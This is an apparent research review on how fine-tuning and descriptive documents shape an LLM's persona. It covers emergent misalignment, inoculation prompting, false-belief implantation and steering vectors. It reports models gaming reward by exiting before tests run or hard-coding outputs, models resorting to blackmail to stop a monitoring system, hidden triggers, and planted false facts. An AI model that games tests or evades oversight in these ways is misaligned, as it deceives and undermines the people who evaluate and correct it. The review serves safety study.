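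Shanahan and colleagues added in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that the model need not settle on one character. They compared a chatbot to a player in a game of 20 questions who never chooses an object. Each answer only has to fit the earlier ones, so a set of objects remains possible, and each answer narrows it. A conversation likewise rules out some characters and leaves others possible. Shanahan and colleagues did not mean that the network holds an explicit list of candidates.

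### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues turned these ideas into what they call the persona selection model, which they do not claim is original. Its first claim is that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, based on real people, fiction and earlier AI systems. Its second is that post-training refines the language model's picture of one character, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with that character. The Assistant's traits are therefore a good guide to how the finished product will behave.

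A base model can play a helpful assistant without further training. Developers have made rudimentary assistants by starting the prompt with 14 sample conversations in which an assistant is helpful, which makes another helpful answer the most likely continuation. Marks and colleagues think post-training has a similar but more lasting effect. It leaves a range of possible Assistants, some more likely than others, and the current conversation narrows that range further.

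Their explanation of transfer from descriptive text is that demonstrations in post-training are only one possible source of evidence about what the Assistant is like. Developers can also teach the model facts about the Assistant directly, as it learned facts about the world in pretraining, and those facts then affect how it plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues apply this explanation to Pangolin's German and to the documents about Llama Nemotron's type hints.

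This account explains some cases that the self-identification account could not. A base model can predict how Pangolin would act without having a self. A story about an office worker who dislikes spreadsheets can also influence the Assistant, if the model treats the story as evidence about the kind of character it is writing.

### Training as evidence

Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter version, the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view. Conditioning here means revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let *h* be a hypothesis about the character, such as "the Assistant cheats on tests", and let d₁ to dₙ be the training documents. If the documents are independent of each other given *h*, then

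P(h | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ P(h) · Π P(dᵢ | h)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before training. Each document multiplies it by the probability of finding such a document if *h* were true. To predict an action *a* in response to a prompt *x*, the model averages over the hypotheses, weighting each by its new probability:

P(a | x, d₁, …, dₙ) = Σ P(a | x, h) · P(h | d₁, …, dₙ)

(A full version would also revise the probabilities in the light of the prompt.)

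As an invented example, suppose the prior probability that the Assistant is a cheat is 0.01, and that each document is 20 times more likely if the Assistant is a cheat than if it is honest. The odds that it is a cheat start at 1 to 99. They rise to 20 to 99 after one document, a probability of about 0.17, and to 400 to 99 after two, a probability of about 0.80. Suppose also that a cheating Assistant cheats 90% of the time and an honest one 1% of the time.

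| Independent documents | Probability that the Assistant is a cheat | Predicted rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 89% |

Real training is very different from this table. In the 2023 chatbot experiment, hundreds of paraphrases had only a modest effect and exact copies had none. Hacking was still uncommon after training on Hu and colleagues' very large pro-hacking corpus.

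Part of the discrepancy arises because real documents are rarely independent. After one document makes a claim, a reworded copy is about equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, so it should multiply the odds by about 1. A careful reader of 300 paraphrases from one source would still put the probability at 0.17, but one who mistook them for independent reports would be nearly certain after three.

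But if a paraphrase is hardly any better as evidence than an exact copy, it is harder to explain why paraphrases worked when copies failed. Perhaps a claim can count as evidence only after training has stored it in a form the model can use when it predicts the character, and varied wording helps with the storing. That is plausible, but the formula has no term for it, and the GPT-3 models could already state Pangolin's habit correctly when asked.

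The formula does better at explaining why demonstrations from other chatbots made the paraphrased descriptions more effective. A description is stronger evidence in a world where chatbots live up to their descriptions. (It's less clear why the demonstrations did nothing without the paraphrases.)

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the account is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on demonstrations of bad conduct in a narrow task leads it to behave badly in unrelated ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which a model trained to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

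Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect with good controls. They fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers to questions about medicine, law or security, and trained comparison models on good answers in the same field. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another language model grade the answers. After harmful training, 17% to 35% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the field. No comparison model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

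To explain this, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would answer the question the way the model was trained to. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more probable, and that Assistant would give bad advice on other subjects too. The same reasoning applies to a case without malice, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

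The prior seems to matter as well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow training, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. This result fits the formula, but also any explanation in which training builds on what is already in the network.

Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning changes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes it as revising the model's estimate of what kind of author is producing the data. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as acquiring lasting dispositions while keeping its general abilities. If the change is an estimate, context should shift it easily, and there is good evidence that it can. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned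 GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when the mix was 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%.

All of this evidence comes from training on demonstrations, so it supports the general idea that training changes the character but provides little evidence on whether descriptions can do it. Vetter and colleagues came closer to testing that. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features inside the models linked to misaligned characters, and found many about villains and domination. They cleaned up these human-written texts, paired each with a suitable question and trained models to give the text as the answer. The highest rate of misaligned answers from any trained model was 4.6%, and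 32% of that model's answers were incoherent.

Vetter and colleagues then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these pairs produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents produced only 4.0% in the same model, so the villainous content mattered, but so did its form. They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. They suggest that training may attach an existing character to the assistant's role, and that a web page about a villain does this poorly. That reading is reasonable, but a supporter of the simulator account could have explained the opposite result just as easily if the web pages had worked.

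### Inoculation prompting

If training on bad answers makes a model behave badly elsewhere because the answers are evidence of a bad character, then giving the model a different explanation for them should prevent this. Inoculation prompting applies this idea by telling the model during training that the undesired behaviour is acceptable or wanted, and leaving the instruction out afterwards. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

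In the formula, what counts is how much likelier the trained answer is from a bad character than from a good one:

P(answer | prompt, bad character) / P(answer | prompt, good character)

For unrequested insecure code, this ratio is well above 1. If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful programmer would write it too, so the ratio falls towards 1 and the answer is only weak evidence of character.

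This implies that a prompt should inoculate better the more reliably it gets the original model to misbehave, which researchers can check before training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on cheating in code, flattery in mathematics, a false pattern in restaurant reviews and toxic replies on Reddit. The correlations between how reliably a prompt produced misbehaviour and how well it inoculated ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was the base model Qwen 2, where none of the inoculation prompts produced any cheating before training, but they still reduced the cheating that the model learned. Wording could also matter a lot, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave".

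Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples plus 90 in which the assistant's answers match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as its favourite composer. All 90 shared an unusual answer format. When asked for its name in that format, the trained model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten more models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". These models called themselves Hitler close to 100% of the time when the instruction was included at test time, but without it four of the ten never did and three did at most 1% of the time.

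So far this agrees with the simulator account, since the instruction explained the odd answers and the model gave them only when the instruction was present. But the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the Hitler persona at substantial rates. A character who understood that sentence would do the opposite, so a learned link between certain words and a certain persona explains the result better. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional personas" for personas that small and apparently harmless cues can trigger.

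Another explanation of inoculation doesn't involve characters. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training does less to change the model as a whole. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalised Spanish, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When later prompted without the instruction, the model wrote in English but still often used capitals. It would be odd to explain this result by saying that the model had drawn a conclusion about anybody's motives.

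A follow-up experiment showed that the instruction can rely on something the model learned earlier. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that it speaks Spanish when told "You are Bob" and writes in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish with one of these sentences in the prompt. "You are Bob" was about as effective as the explicit instruction at keeping the model from learning Spanish, but "You are Alice" was much less effective against capitals. A persona can serve as an inoculation, but the less-surprise explanation also predicts this, since "You are Bob" makes Spanish less surprising.

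The two explanations make different predictions about training on answers that would be surprising from any character. On the conditioning view, such an answer isn't evidence for one character over another, so training on it shouldn't change the Assistant's character. On the less-surprise view, it should still push the model to change. Wichers and colleagues' correlations don't distinguish between the two explanations, because a prompt that makes bad answers more likely also makes them less surprising.

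### Where conditioning breaks down

Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict conditioning view somewhat too strong. One of their reasons is a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue an unfinished user message. In the message, the user says that a coin flip will decide the model's task. Heads means calculating a dice probability, which the model likes, and tails means working out how to poison a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message stops just before the user reports the result.

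Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its bias towards the outcome the Assistant would like held across 50 variants, including ones with the tasks swapped between heads and tails. Sonnet 4.5's base model usually gave each side about 50%. Pure prediction wouldn't make coins favour the Assistant, and the text was outside the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, among them that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, or that the model has come to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Whichever is right, post-training has done more than refine how the model represents one character.

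The order of training also matters. It should not if training only collects evidence, because evidence is combined by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained models on harmful advice and on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious. When the consciousness examples came second, the model gave fewer harmful answers and rated itself as less misaligned. When they came first, harmful answers hardly changed, and the model rated itself as more misaligned.

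Even with the same data, the result depends on which part of the network the researchers allow to change. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or flattering answers and measured how often the trait appeared within the trained topic and outside it. Across models and most training settings, the two rates followed a simple relation:

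Φ⁻¹(rate outside the topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate within the topic)

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and the slope β measures how quickly the trait spreads as the model learns it. For unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when the team trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when it trained only the last three. The examples were the same in both cases, so they implied the same things about the Assistant's character, but the trait spread to different degrees. The conditioning formula has no term for the choice of layers. Flattery, however, spread almost completely whichever layers the team trained.

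Fine-tuning may also damage how the model plays each character. In the formula, training changes only how probable each character is, not how each one would act. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after training on insecure code. Its answers to the same question while playing the same person also varied more between attempts.

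They see this as a failure of the mechanism that keeps characters distinct, in addition to any shift towards a darker Assistant. But training on secure code also raised extreme ratings considerably, to 48%, so some of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general. The models did about as well as before on a test of knowledge, which suggests they had not lost ability in general.

### How much does the character explain?

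Marks and colleagues do not know how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from the Assistant character. At one extreme, the model might have alien goals and merely play the Assistant. At the other, it might be a neutral simulation in which only the characters have goals. They also consider a position in between, where post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play.

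They illustrate this with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Suppose a developer trains the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, the model misleads users although neither character lies. Training the model on documents that describe its characters as honest might then achieve nothing, because they are already honest.

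The character may also be less unified than expected. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The models trained on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when the team sampled ten answers to each question, these three models gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions.

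The same three models also tended to pick out their harmless answers as their own and to reject their harmful ones, which is harder to explain as a villain claiming to be good. Weckauff and colleagues note that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be, and Marks and colleagues never claimed that it would be coherent. This result therefore doesn't contradict their theory, but the lack of a prediction about coherence makes the theory harder to use to predict what a model will do.

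### Does the account forbid anything?

Once a result is known, it's usually possible to name a character who fits it. If models trained on insecure code had stayed well behaved, a supporter of the simulator account could have said that most insecure code is written by careless programmers who mean no harm. Since the models turned malicious, the supporter points to saboteurs instead. A fair reply is that the training examples contain flaws far more consistently than carelessness would produce, but nobody specified beforehand how probable each character was.

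Tan and colleagues found a case that is even harder to explain this way. They trained a model to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Such tastes don't obviously suggest a malicious character, but they propose that the model infers malice from the data. They tested this explanation, which looks post hoc, by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. This substantially reduced the misalignment, as one would expect if the model had been inferring malice.

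Researchers could make the account properly testable by using the original model to estimate how probable a set of documents is under each of several hypotheses about the Assistant. They would calculate the expected shift before training on the documents. Wichers and colleagues did something similar when they measured each prompt's effect on the model before training it. The same method should work for descriptive text.

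The account predicts some failures of transfer. A description should have little effect if the prompt calls up a different character from the one described. This could be why the models trained on documents about Claude's principles answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what "you" think. A description should also have little effect if there is enough evidence against it. In the invented example, three documents multiply the odds of a cheating Assistant by 8,000. But if each honest answer in post-training is just 10% more likely to come from an honest Assistant than from a cheating one, 100 such answers multiply the odds of an honest Assistant by nearly 14,000. A model could then state exactly what the documents claim and still behave as if it had never been trained on them.

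Marks and colleagues also allow that a model may fail because it is not capable enough to play the character well. That could account for almost any failure unless someone checks what the model can do. It can't fully explain the failures of the 2023 chatbots, since the same models did better with the description in the prompt. The conditioning formula doesn't explain that difference either, because a sentence about Pangolin is the same evidence about Pangolin wherever the model reads it.

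## Does the model obey the description as if it were an instruction?

If a prompt states that Pangolin answers in German and then asks for Pangolin's reply, a capable chatbot will usually write German. On the instruction account, training on the same sentence stores it in the weights, and the model later obeys it as if it stood at the top of the prompt. For a description *d*, a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the account claims that

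p(y | x) after training on d ≈ p(y | d, x) before training on d

In the 2023 chatbot experiment, the models did better with the description in the prompt than when they had learned it from training documents. This may be because a remembered instruction has a weaker effect than a visible one. But if models obey descriptions as instructions, both should still push behaviour in the same direction, so the same message should have broadly similar effects in a prompt and in documents. Training on descriptions should also do little to change the behaviour of models that haven't been trained to follow instructions.

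Some of the evidence looks like obedience. The X100 model's reasoning included arguments about whether it should add a section sign, as if a rule might require one. Mistral-7B's results are evidence against obedience, because it acted on its descriptions far less often in the chat format, where models learn to obey instructions, than in plain text.

### Can a base model obey?

The GPT-3 and LLaMA models that learned behaviours from descriptions in 2023 were base models. If base models can't follow instructions, these models weren't obeying the descriptions as if they were instructions.

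A language model can learn to follow instructions from training on answers alone. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on 1,030 good answers with the questions removed. This training shows what an answer looks like but not which question it belongs to. Another language model then judged the results against those of models trained on questions and answers together, with a 50% win rate meaning equal quality. The answer-only models won about 43% of the comparisons, while the base models without fine-tuning won 2.4% and 4.7%.

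The base models could apparently already match answers to questions. Llama-2 gave the right answer a higher probability than a good answer to a different question 80% of the time, compared with 77% for its instruction-trained version. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model gives even higher probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another question.

It takes little to change this. Training Llama-2 only on poems raised its win rate to 23%, but it still wrote ordinary prose when asked about other things. Three handwritten rules raised the win rate to 24% without any training. The rules made an answer more likely to end as it grew longer, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. These results would be less surprising if the pretraining data contained instructions, as it often does, but the developers of OLMo had not deliberately included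 any.

So a base model could in principle have obeyed a description of Pangolin. But in all these tests the instruction was in the prompt, whereas the model had learned Pangolin's habit only in training. Also, not every kind of fine-tuning brings out the ability. Training on chess games left Llama-2 at 2.1%, and descriptions of chatbots don't look much like answers either. The reply also makes the account harder to test, because if every base model can follow instructions, the account no longer predicts that transfer will be absent in any kind of language model.

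### Learning which statements to use

Models can learn to rely on some sources more than others, much as people do when deciding which instructions to follow. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They took 4,000 famous people, replaced most of their names with random strings, and fine-tuned the base model Pythia-2.8B on questions and answers about them. Separate lines of training text defined the strings, stating for instance that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. One tag marked definitions that always agreed with the answers, and the other marked definitions that never did.

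In a second stage, the model saw definitions of new strings but no questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked it about the people those strings stood for. The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, although this time both tags came with correct definitions. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. The training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict both equally well but made more use of those with the reliable tag when answering. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed what the model learned from the second.

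The demonstrations from other chatbots may have helped in the same way in the 2023 experiment.

The model probably doesn't recall a definition and then decide whether to trust it, although the result at first seems to fit the instruction account, since a sensible reader obeys a source that has proved reliable. To do this with a remembered instruction, the model would need to remember where it came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity while it answered questions. With the usual word order, the classifiers could not identify which tag a definition had carried, though they could when the string came before the tag.

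Another possibility is that the difference arises during learning. A small training step on a definition *d* moves the weights against the gradient of its loss, ∇L_d. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on a question *q* by

ΔL_q ≈ −η · (∇L_d · ∇L_q)

where η is the step size. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model learns the definition and its answer stays the same. After the first stage, gradients for new definitions with the reliable tag were indeed better aligned with those for the matching questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know what produces the alignment, and they can't explain why a tag the model had never seen did better than the reliable one on one test.

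This mechanism does not involve obedience. The same effect appeared, weakly, in a small language model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and also in an image-recognition network, though neither had ever learned to follow instructions.

The cues that mattered were artificial, and more natural ones may matter less. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) varied whether the experts and institutions in synthetic documents were famous, invented or absent. This made no difference to how far the model accepted the claims. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that training on documents that flag a claim as false can make a model believe it. A model that treated documents as instructions should at least respond to a warning to disregard them. These findings don't contradict the experiment with tags, because its first stage had taught the model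 what the tags meant. But they suggest that a cue that is obvious to a human may have no effect on a model.

### The same facts in a prompt and in documents

Slocum and colleagues also directly compared supplying a fact in a prompt with supplying it through training documents. They used 24 false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had Claude write 20 versions of the prompt for each claim and kept the most convincing one. To test the documents, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 texts about a single claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

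Prompting and document training both influenced related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. When the researchers told each model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense, the prompted model often abandoned the claim, but the document-trained model mostly kept it. The same happened in a four-turn debate with another model.

Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false claim was true. The model maintained the claim well under direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. If training on documents worked like a remembered instruction to act as though cakes bake at 450°F, the document-trained model should also have abandoned the claim under scrutiny. It did so only for the least plausible claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

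When a model trained on documents defends a false claim as fact and applies it in unrelated work, its behaviour is hard to distinguish from belief. The model may still be following an instruction that it can't recognise as one, because the false sentence isn't in its context, where a prompted model could see and disown it.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) combined the two methods. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false facts and put each document's fact in a special tag in the system prompt. They then put new false facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The original model often acted on the tagged fact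 too, but it nearly always said where the fact came from.

When a user objected, the trained model still backed down more often than models trained on documents about the one fact in question. It also sometimes wrote phrases like "the provided facts state that", which Sutradhar and Roger describe as treating the fact as an instruction rather than as knowledge. For events after the end of its training data, the model fell short on every test because it attributed the fact to the prompt. Reinforcement learning made such phrases rarer, but it may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the fact's source.

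A sentence in a prompt can act like an instruction or like a belief, depending on the model's earlier training. Training a model on documents about a single claim usually produces something closer to belief. But those claims are about cakes and planets, and a model might respond differently to a description of how AIs behave.

### Telling a model that reward hacking is acceptable

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) made this comparison for a description of behaviour. Learning to hack rewards can lead to emergent misalignment, which inoculation prompting can prevent. They asked whether training on documents beforehand could also prevent the misalignment.

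They generated about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens in total, and trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on them and an equal number of ordinary web documents. The generated documents describe a future in which AI developers have come to welcome reward hacking because it exposes flaws in their tests. One is a magazine article from 2035 about how the industry came to embrace reward hacking.

The documents seemed to work. When asked directly, the model endorsed reward hacking far more than the original model did, and this view also affected how it handled tasks where reward hacking was only indirectly relevant. It kept endorsing reward hacking when told to distrust its training, when asked to criticise its own answer, and when debating another model. It also rated examples of hacking higher, whether they were presented as its own work or another AI's.

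Jose and Stastny then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt described how to cheat by exiting the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. They did four runs with the document-trained model, five with the original model, and five with the original model and an added prompt saying that cheating was acceptable. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost all the time.

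The misalignment score averaged ten measures. Eight came from an automated audit in which Claude put the model through difficult conversations. The other two tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and whether it would frame a colleague for a regulatory violation to expand its own role.

Runs that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 without documents or an added prompt, and between 0.37 and 0.55 with the documents. The document-trained models were worse on all ten measures. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so the probability of the scores separating the groups this completely by chance is 1/126, or 0.008. The added prompt kept scores close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

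Part of the difference existed before the models learned to hack. The documents alone raised the rate of misconduct in the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, and Jose and Stastny can't fully explain why. The averages excluding that scenario were as follows.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
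| Documents approving of hacking | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Learning to hack therefore did about four times as much damage after the documents as without them. Reinforcement learning on coding problems that could not be hacked took the document-trained model only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from the hacking. This is evidence against the instruction account, because the documents increased the damage while the prompt reduced it. A weak effect in the same direction as the prompt's could have meant that the model remembered the message faintly.

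### How similar were the two messages?

The prompt and the documents differed in wording. Both versions of the prompt contained direct requests about the task. One gave the model the sole goal of getting its code past the grading script. The other was a request to hack whenever it could, because this would help the researchers, and included a statement that hacking counted as aligned behaviour here. The documents contained no requests and described what other people had come to think.

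The documents gave the model nothing to obey, and a supporter of the instruction account could say so in its defence. But "Pangolin answers in German" isn't a request either, so if only requests count, the account no longer covers most descriptive text.

The documents may also have presented a different behaviour as good from the one the model was trained on. In the magazine article, a good AI finds a loophole and tells its developers about it. In the coding problems, the model exploited the loophole and was rewarded whether or not it reported anything. A careful reader of the article could conclude that this was the wrong way to hack. But the trained model rated its own hacking outputs more favourably than the original model did, so it doesn't seem to have distinguished between reported and unreported hacks, at least in what it said.

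A more basic difference is that the documents' message stayed in the weights, whereas the prompt had been removed before testing. An inoculation prompt can work partly by tying the bad behaviour to a cue that is later absent, and the documents provided no such cue.

That also means the prompt may work less completely than it appears to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models could still give misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including one that called the model a direct, honest assistant.

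### Adding a link and overriding one

Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override an existing association. Pretraining presumably links reward hacking with bad conduct, so learning one brings out the other. To check this, they tried to create a link the model did not already have. They wrote about 19,000 documents, some 59 million tokens, describing a world in which AIs that hack also tend to be consequentialists, meaning they judge actions by their results.

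The model gave consequentialist reasons for its moral choices significantly more often after it had both trained on these documents and learned to reward hack. Either one alone made little difference. The documents therefore determined what else the model learned when it learned to hack, although they didn't instruct it to reason this way.

The contrast is suggestive, but a weak dose of documents can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the existing link between hacking and bad conduct has a strength of 10 and the documents can shift a link by 1. They would raise a new link from 0 to 1, which might be noticeable, and lower the old one from 10 to 9. Misalignment should then have fallen slightly, but it rose. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the old link instead. This is plausible because a text arguing that hacking is not a sign of misalignment still mentions the two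 together, and Mayne and colleagues showed that models can miss a denial. Nobody has tested this explanation on these documents.

Training can also override existing beliefs, as when Slocum and colleagues' documents replaced many facts that the model had learned in pretraining. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted fairly well how firmly training implanted it, with r² near 0.6 on most measures. Adding a belief and overriding one therefore probably differ only in degree.

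*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested an easier case, using a new token with no earlier meaning for the documents to override. The team added the token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-weight Nvidia base model, then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents. These explained that the token marks a quarantine mode, in which AIs may misbehave for research, and that AIs behave well outside it. After basic chat training, the team fine-tuned the model on harmful advice about money, medicine and extreme sports, with prompts that placed it in quarantine mode. They then tested it without the token.

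| Training and test prompt | Harmful advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No documents, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Documents, ordinary prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Documents, "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Documents, "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Documents, "quarantine mode" in ordinary words | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The first two rows support Jose and Stastny's view, because documents that gave meaning to a new token limited the spread of bad behaviour. But the training prompt also contained a cue that was missing at test time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the advantage of a new association. Documents saying that the mode makes an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge also helped somewhat. Many of the documents contained sample conversations with harmful advice, so they were partly demonstrations.

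The method was also fragile. It did not work consistently in a model with 30 billion weights and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion. It worked less well with 1.8 billion tokens of documents than with 300 million. An ordinary inoculation prompt was better at preventing harmful advice and about as good at preventing other misalignment.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that, in models trained by reinforcement learning, a prompt that negated the statement about quarantine mode often still brought out the bad behaviour. An obedient reader would not do this. The models were responding to the token more than to what the sentence said about it.

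## What changes inside the network?

Training on a description can affect a model only by changing its weights, so every explanation of transfer implies a particular change inside the network. The fifth account, which makes the boldest claim about this change, holds that training often teaches the network to add nearly the same quantity to its internal state on every input, and that this addition produces the new behaviour. Researchers can test the claim by adding the quantity themselves.

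### Vectors, probes and adapters

As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. This list is a vector, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in that space, so that the further the activations lie along a direction, the more strongly the text has that property.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to the activations while the model runs. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, alongside it, so that an input x produces

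h = (W + (α/r) · BA) x

The rank r limits how many independent directions the adapter can push in, and α sets the strength of the push.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, truth corresponds to the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), and a sentence produces the activations (2, 1). A probe measures how far the activations lie along v, which is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If its threshold is 4, it classifies the sentence as false. Adding the steering vector 3v = (1.8, 2.4) moves the activations to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the score to 5, so the probe now classifies the sentence as true. A rank-1 adapter whose B is v also moves the activations only along v, but A determines the distance, which can vary with the input. If the distance is close to 3 on every input, the adapter has nearly the same effect as adding 3v.

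A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Nearly the same vector on every input

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines four tasks from earlier work, using Google's open model Gemma 3 12B.

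| Task | Training data | What the test asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe | choices that are always risky, or always safe, without labels | whether the model is risk-seeking or cautious |
| Risk backdoor | risky choices if the prompt contains a trigger, safe ones otherwise | whether the model has a hidden trigger |
| Locations | distances and directions between a codenamed city and known cities | the city's real name, and facts about it |
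| Functions | inputs and outputs of a codenamed function | a description of the function in words or code |

They first found that an adapter on one well-chosen layer did at least as well as adapters on every layer, except on the backdoor task, where both failed the test. They then recorded the vectors that the one-layer adapter added at 40 tokens. Half of the tokens came from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Nelson chasing the French fleet. For the three tasks they compared in this way, almost all pairs of vectors lay along the same line. (They ignored whether two vectors pointed the same way or in opposite ways along it, so this alone doesn't show that the push was constant.)

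To test whether the direction was enough to cause the behaviour, they extracted it from the adapter and added it to the model without the adapter. On the Functions task, this matched the adapter in early layers, though it was less consistent and generalised less well. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on every task except the backdoor. The vector from the cautious model was partly readable. The words closest to it included "lowering", "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo was closest to meaningless fragments.

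The trained vector was constant, but for Locations and Functions, Wang, Engels and colleagues added it only at the tokens of the codename. The vectors they trained to make "City 12345" stand for London were almost unrelated to the difference between the activations for "London" and those for the codename, which would have been an obvious choice of vector to add. For a given function, training again from a different random start gave a noticeably different vector. Several different vectors can apparently have the same effect, so calling any one of them the network's concept of London would be too simple.

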